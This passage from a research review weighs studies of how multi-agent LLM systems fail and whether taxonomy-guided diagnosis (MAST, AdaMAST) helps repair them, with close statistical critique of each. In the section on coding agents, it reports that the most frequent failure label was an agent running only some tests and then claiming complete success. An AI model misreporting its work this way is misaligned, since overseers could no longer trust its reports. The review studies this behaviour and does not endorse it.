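The experiments with unequal partners give better evidence of joint fault. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored an average of 0.352, and two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.869. A pair with one of each scored about 0.73, whichever model spoke first. Replacing either of the two weak agents therefore recovered about 73% of the difference. These two shares must overlap, so for at least 46% of the difference, replacing either agent alone would have been enough, as in the login example.

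The same calculation gives a minimum of 31% with GPT-5 as the stronger partner and 65% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It relies on the assumption that a mixed pair never does better than two strong agents or worse than two weak ones on the same puzzle. Replacing an agent also changes everything it does, not just one mistake. Sun and colleagues tested only these three combinations, so the figures are better evidence that joint faults are common in such puzzles than of their exact frequency.

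*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses a similar design for group decisions. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks modeled partly on psychology experiments called hidden profiles. Every agent receives some shared facts and a private clue, and the group can identify the right option only by combining the clues. According to *Consilience* (2026), groups built from 15 models often agreed on a wrong answer even though they had enough information between them. Human groups have the same weakness, spending more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one person has.

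Hidden profiles are a plausible source of failures in which no agent is at fault. Each agent may sensibly prefer the option best supported by its own information, and the group can fail because they all do. But the agents could also have shared their clues or asked for each other's, so whether any of them is at fault depends on what their instructions required.

*Consilience* adds that larger or generally stronger models were not reliably better at pooling information in HiddenBench, unlike in the puzzles of Sun and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference, since an agent with half a maze can see that something is missing, while an agent in a hidden-profile task may already have what looks like a good answer.

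### What share can be defended

The studies count different things, and only some of them correspond to one of the three meanings.

| Evidence | What it counts | Meaning it bears on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Labels for problems that involve two parties | Joint fault, loosely | About 10% of labels |
| Zhang and colleagues | One responsible agent per failure | None | All 184 runs, by design |
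| *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* | Steps that experts blame | None; it measures disagreement | One expert alone blamed 56% of the steps |
| Wang and colleagues | Earliest faults in the brief, tools or surroundings | Outside fault | 13% of runs |
| Wang and colleagues | Runs with a second independent fault | Several faults, though perhaps by one agent | 36% of runs |
| Wang and colleagues | Crashes caused by a content filter | Outside fault, though rarely the only one | 45% of Magentic-One runs in Who&When |
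| Sun and colleagues | Score lost because two agents must coordinate | Joint fault, with some faults by one agent | 39% to 57% of the missing score |

Outside faults account for about one failed run in eight, by the most defensible estimate. That estimate comes from a small sample of older systems, and a language model did the annotation. The share could easily be higher in deployed systems, because most of these runs were short question-answering tasks in a controlled setting with few external systems that could fail.

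A broader estimate combines the 12 runs in which the failure began outside the agents with the 34 that had a second fault. The published totals don't show how many runs are in both groups, so the combined share could be anywhere from 36% (if all 12 are among the 34) to 48% (if none are). The remaining 52% to 64% of runs would have a single recorded fault, committed by an agent. On this evidence, looking for one faulty agent would be reasonable in somewhat more than half of failures and incomplete in the rest.

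This estimate depends on what counts as a fault. In 60 of the 95 runs, an agent had evidence against the error and did not act on it. That agent was sometimes the one that had made the error and sometimes a verifier or a manager. If developers expect every agent to act on such evidence, many runs with one recorded fault would count as joint faults, and failures with a single faulty agent could be the minority.

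No comparable figure exists for failures in which no agent is at fault. To produce one, annotators would have to compare each agent's behavior with its instructions and everything it had received, and they would need the option of blaming no agent. Sun and colleagues offer only indirect evidence. In 12.8% of failed conversations, their model annotator found none of the four communication breakdowns in their scheme. But the agents in some of those conversations may have made reasoning mistakes, which a developer could reasonably call an agent's fault.

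## Repairs guided by a taxonomy and what they gain

A developer can use a failure taxonomy without determining which agent was at fault. She labels a batch of failed runs, picks the most frequent failure modes, and changes the prompts or the team's structure to prevent them. Then she runs the system again and labels the new traces to see whether those modes have become rarer and whether others have replaced them. Cemri, Pan and colleagues published their annotator as a Python package so that developers can do this on their own systems.

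Even a successful repair may be weak evidence that the failure was labeled correctly. A rule that specialists must pass on requirements could prevent failures like the AppWorld login simply because it makes agents write fuller messages.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues match possible repairs to MAST's three categories rather than to its fourteen modes, so labelling a failure narrows the choice of repair only a little. They suggest standard message formats, among other repairs, for inter-agent misalignment, though they argue elsewhere that such formats are often not enough, because agents fail to share information even when they can write to each other freely.

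### MAST's two case studies

Cemri, Pan and colleagues tried the loop on AG2 and ChatDev, with one change of prompts and one change of structure for each.

The AG2 system had a student agent and an assistant that could run Python. The improved prompt had a clearer layout and a new section on verification. The new structure had three agents: a problem solver that reasoned without tools, a coder that wrote and ran Python, and a verifier that reviewed the discussion. Only the verifier could end the conversation. The researchers tested the system on 200 problems from GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems with small changes meant to cause mistakes, and repeated the test six times.

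In ChatDev, the chief product officer agent sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the constraints. The new prompts allowed only the superior agent to end a conversation and told the reviewing agents to look for task-specific edge cases. The new structure turned ChatDev's one-way sequence of phases into a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review.

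| System and tasks | Original | Better prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, GSM-Plus | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, GSM-Plus | 84.25% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| ChatDev, ProgramDev | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short Python problems) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

With GPT-4, the better prompt clearly helped AG2, but the gain from the new structure could easily be chance (p = 0.4 on a Wilcoxon test, which compares scores by rank). With GPT-4o, both changes helped (p = 0.03). If the test was paired, 0.03 is the lowest value that six repetitions can produce, and the changed system scored higher in all six. But the repetitions used the same 200 problems, so the test does not show how much of the gain would carry over to other problems.

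The ChatDev percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 tasks out of 32. The paper's appendix lists 30 tasks, but gains of 9.4 and 15.6 points match three and five tasks out of 32. Even if the new structure kept all eight original successes and added five, a two-sided exact test would give a p-value of about 0.06. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the gains are about one and three problems.

These gains look different as a share of each system's failures. The better prompt removed about a third of AG2's failures with GPT-4, and the new structure removed about a fifth of ChatDev's failures on ProgramDev.

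Cemri, Pan and colleagues report no comparison between their repairs and untargeted changes of equal effort, such as a prompt rewritten just as carefully by someone who hadn't seen the labels. The review loop also gives ChatDev more chances to correct a program, so part of its gain could come from extra computation. Each change also altered several things at once. The case studies are therefore weak evidence that the taxonomy helped anyone find the right design.

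### Two readings of the modest gains

Most of the ProgramDev tasks still failed after the repairs. Cemri, Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that such systems need deeper redesign, but the common failure labels may instead not correspond to the causes that matter.

The second round of labels could help decide between these readings. If the systems need redesign, the targeted failure modes should remain common after a small repair. If the labels miss the causes, those modes should become rarer while the tasks continue to fail.

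One detail of the ChatDev study fits the second reading. Cemri, Pan and colleagues classify an officer agent that ends a discussion without the chief executive's agreement as disobeying its role, but that failure mode makes up only 1.5% of MAST's October 2025 labels. Unless it is far more common in ChatDev, much of the 9.4-point gain may have come from the instructions to the reviewing agents.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies* contains better evidence, though it comes from a single coding agent, not a team. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues had GPT-5 label 150 runs of Anthropic's Claude Code on 50 tasks under three kinds of feedback. Of these runs, 34% failed. The most common label, given to 61 runs, was for running only some of the tests and reporting complete success. Only 12 runs were labeled for a patch that changed far more code than necessary.

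Of the 61 runs with partial testing, 25 failed (41%), compared with 29% of the runs without it. If partial testing caused that whole difference, eliminating it would prevent about 7 failures. Of the 12 runs with an overbroad patch, 11 failed. By the same calculation, eliminating overbroad patches would prevent 7 or 8 failures. A developer who went by frequency would start with partial testing, which is five times as common but offers no larger gain. Ranking modes by the number of extra failures among the runs that have them would be better, but it requires labeling successful runs too.

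The number of failure labels for the same agent also fell without a matching rise in success. With no added feedback, the agent received 51 labels across 50 runs and solved 30 tasks. With feedback based on MAST, it received 36 labels and solved 34 tasks. With feedback based on AdaMAST, which creates a taxonomy for each target, it received 48 labels and solved 35 tasks.

The first reading also has some support. In a separate experiment with SWE-agent, another single coding agent, cases where the main problem was stray material in the patch fell from 13 to 0 with AdaMAST's feedback, while cases where the agent checked its work only with improvised tests rose from 12 to 14. Naming the bad habit stopped the first failure but not the second, so each reading is probably right for some failure modes.

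### Taxonomies as checklists during a run

In those experiments, an agent used the taxonomy as a checklist while it worked. It paused at set points, compared its recent steps with the listed failures, and tried to repair any it found. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 reported bugs. Reflexion, an older method, has the agent write a free-text critique of its work instead of using a checklist.

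| Feedback | SWE-agent with GPT-5, one run per task | Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, three runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 (50%) | 96 of 150 (64.0%) |
| Free-text reflection | 30 of 50 (60%) | Not tested |
| MAST's fixed list | 34 of 50 (68%) | 101 of 150 (67.3%) |
| AdaMAST's list | 35 of 50 (70%) | 106 of 150 (70.7%) |

The two-point difference between MAST and AdaMAST on SWE-agent is a single task, even though Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues created AdaMAST's list from SWE-agent's runs on this same benchmark and MAST's list was made without them. The adaptive taxonomy therefore has almost no advantage in this test. The difference from free-text reflection is five tasks, which is promising but, as with ChatDev, could not reach a p-value below 0.06.

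The gain over no feedback is clearer, but free-text reflection accounts for half of it, so part of the gain comes simply from reflecting.

On Claude Code, AdaMAST beat the unmodified agent in all three rounds, by five, four and one tasks. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues describe the benefit as turning unreliable successes into reliable ones, but the counts only partly support this. The agent solved 28 tasks in every round with AdaMAST and 27 without it, while total successes on the remaining tasks across the three rounds rose from 15 to 22. Most of the gain came from tasks that the agent still solved in only some rounds. In the one round with published costs, the agent cost about the same with feedback ($27) as without it ($26), so extra computation is unlikely to explain the gain.

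*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies* has its best control in a smaller test of 133 questions about office documents. Both versions of the agent had the same pauses and the same chance to make repairs, but only one had a taxonomy. It answered 69 questions exactly right, and the other answered 59. The agent solved twenty questions only with the taxonomy and ten only without it, which gives a p-value of about 0.10. When the scoring accepted numerical answers within 5% of the correct one, the difference shrank to one question. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues ran each version once and rightly present the result as a demonstration.

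### Taxonomies in search and selection

AdaMAST can also guide a program that repeatedly rewrites a team of agents and keeps the versions that score well. After a version fails, the program receives either a free-text critique or a list of failure codes with quoted evidence.

| Benchmark | Test problems | Before the search | Free-text critique | AdaMAST codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS (competitive programming) | 132 | 20.8% | 26.0% | 32.7% |
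| OlympiadBench (competition mathematics) | 655 | 84.6% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (science questions) | 40 | 21.3% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| TheoremQA (university mathematics) | 30 | 39.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| DROP (reasoning about a text) | 30 | 80.3% | 88.2% | 91.7% |

AdaMAST's codes did better on all five benchmarks. Repeating the experiment with a Gemini model also produced gains on the four benchmarks tested. On OlympiadBench, which has the most test problems, the system found with AdaMAST solved 26 more problems than the one found with free-text critiques. A search guided by MAST's fixed list gained 10.

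In the OlympiadBench run, the label for badly combined answers also led to a structural repair. The search program stopped using the verifier to accept or reject answers and instead used it to raise the scores of answers it approved. The number of problems solved, out of the 20 used during the search, rose from 10 to 11.

However, each OlympiadBench figure comes from a single search, and the searches ran for different numbers of rounds. The search with free-text critiques ended after 26 rounds, while AdaMAST's continued to 97 and made its last two improvements after round 60. The researchers describe the budgets as equal, and AdaMAST was already ahead by round 10, but the extra rounds may explain some of the final difference.

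Three smaller experiments raise doubts about how much the codes themselves contribute. On TheoremQA, the search reached 61.1% when the researchers rewrote the same diagnosis as ordinary prose, compared with 56.7% with the codes. Moving the codes from the evaluation results to the system message lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 46.7%, a larger effect than the advantage of codes over free text. On MMLU-Pro, searches using taxonomies made for the wrong subject reached 33.3% and 35.6%, compared with 37.8% for the right one. The right taxonomy had reached 42.5% in the main comparison, so chance differences between searches seem to be about as large as the effect of the subject. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues accept that codes are not always better than prose, but argue that they are valuable because they can be created once and reused.

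Selection is a different task, because it repairs nothing. A verifier looks at five finished runs of the same task and picks the one most likely to have succeeded. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which involve work on a computer's command line, AdaMAST's codes raised accuracy well above that of a single run with all three agents tested:

| Agent | Single run | MAST's list | AdaMAST's codes | Perfect choice |
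|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 61.8% | 68.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 69.0% | 72.4% | 80.5% |
| ForgeCode | 81.8% | 88.8% | 89.9% | 89.9% |

But codes made for mathematics competitions worked just as well, with 74.2% on Terminus-2 and 72.4% on Claude Code. Such codes can hardly describe what went wrong in a command-line session. The verifier also uses simple signals such as the number of errors in the log, and a program learns how much weight to give each signal. These signals and the learned weights probably account for most of the verifier's performance. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and base their main claims on the other two uses.

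### Repairing a run or running it again

A failed run may succeed on a second attempt without any changes. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan and colleagues tested whether diagnosis does better than simply rerunning the system, using their 536 failed web runs from AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One.

The method uses simple rules to flag suspicious steps, such as a repeated action or an error the agents ignored. A language model then confirms or rejects each one, using the four categories derived from MAST. The software replays the recorded run up to the first step that scores high enough, adds a message with the category and the evidence, and lets the agents continue from there.

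| Method | Attempts | Failed runs rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Generic request to recheck the last step | 1 | 7 (1.3%) |
| Generic request to recheck a random step | 1 | 20 (3.7%) |
| Complete rerun with a critic's general advice | Up to 3 | 20 (3.7%) |
| Complete rerun with self-reflection | Up to 3 | 23 (4.3%) |
| Complete rerun without advice | Up to 3 | 37 (6.9%) |
| Message about the suspicious step | 1 | 108 (20.1%) |

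Guided intervention rescued almost three times as many runs as plain reruns did, and it did the best in all three frameworks. Generic advice did no better than plain reruns. These results are the strongest evidence so far that a diagnosis derived from MAST can help repair a run.

Plain reruns may have rescued fewer failures than they should have. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. At that rate, about 34 of the 64 successes in the original collection would fail on a single rerun. If a rerun is simply another draw from the same system, about as many failures should turn into successes, and noticeably more over three reruns. Three reruns rescued 37 in total. One possible reason is that the rerun prompt asked for only a final answer and a short note on what evidence would be needed, which may have discouraged the agents from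 browsing.

The amount of computation is also unclear. The 499 failures that plain reruns did not rescue would have required 1,497 attempts, yet the researchers recorded only 1,021 model calls for that method, compared with 1,328 for the guided method. Some rerun calls may be missing from the count, or many attempts may have crashed early. These problems probably don't explain the gap between 37 and 108, but they make its exact size uncertain.

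It is also hard to tell which part of the method helped. The guided message differed from the random-step control in both location and content, and Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the two separately. A generic message at the right step might have worked almost as well, in which case the benefit would come from finding the step and not from the MAST category.

The method found a suspicious step in all 536 failures, but the researchers did not try it on successful runs. This matters because a developer usually doesn't know during a run whether it will fail, and a detector that also interrupts good runs could turn some of them into failures.

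A rescued run can also count as a success when the agents lacked the evidence for their answer. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. They never obtained the weather records, and under two of the rerun methods they correctly reported that they could not answer. In the plain rerun, they gave the accepted answer, 30%, but acknowledged relying on general historical patterns.

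*AgentDebug* looks for the earliest serious error and gives the agent feedback on it. Its reported relative gain of 26% needs the same kind of comparison. The gain is also hard to interpret without the starting point, since 26% would be about 5 points for an agent that solves 20% of its tasks and 13 points for one that solves 50%. *ProbeAgent* (2026) instead uses the explanation of one failure to write new executable tests for the same pattern in other tasks. For instance, an agent that forgets to export a CSV file after analyzing data might also forget to export a JSON file after querying a database.

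### What a fair test would need

A convincing test would compare four versions of the same system on the same tasks, with an equal budget of model calls:

| Version | What the agents receive | What a gain over the previous version would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | Another attempt | |
| Labels absent | A generic request to recheck a given step | Pausing at that step helps |
| Labels shuffled | Advice based on another run's labels | Specific advice helps even if it is wrong |
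| Labels correct | Advice based on the run's own labels | The diagnosis helps |

To shuffle the labels, researchers would exchange them among the failed runs of one system, so that each failure mode appears as often as before but usually with the wrong run. The step and the message length should stay the same. For a permanent change like those in MAST's case studies, the equivalent control is an equally careful repair of a failure the system rarely has. In AppWorld, researchers could compare a rule about passing on requirements with an equally detailed rule about repeated steps.

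None of the studies above includes all four versions. Luan and colleagues included plain reruns and generic messages but no shuffled labels. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues tested taxonomies for the wrong subject in search and selection. They did not test them as checklists during a run, although they report some of their clearest gains from using checklists that way.

The people who write the repairs should not see the test tasks, and the test should include runs that would have succeeded without the repairs, so that it also counts any damage the repairs do. It also needs more tasks than most of these studies used. In the test on office documents, the two versions had different outcomes on 23% of the questions. At that rate, a study would need about 310 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 7.5 points, and about 4,400 to detect a gain of two points. Repeating each task several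 times would reduce the number of tasks needed by averaging out some of the randomness in the agents' behavior, but it would not make up for a narrow choice of tasks.
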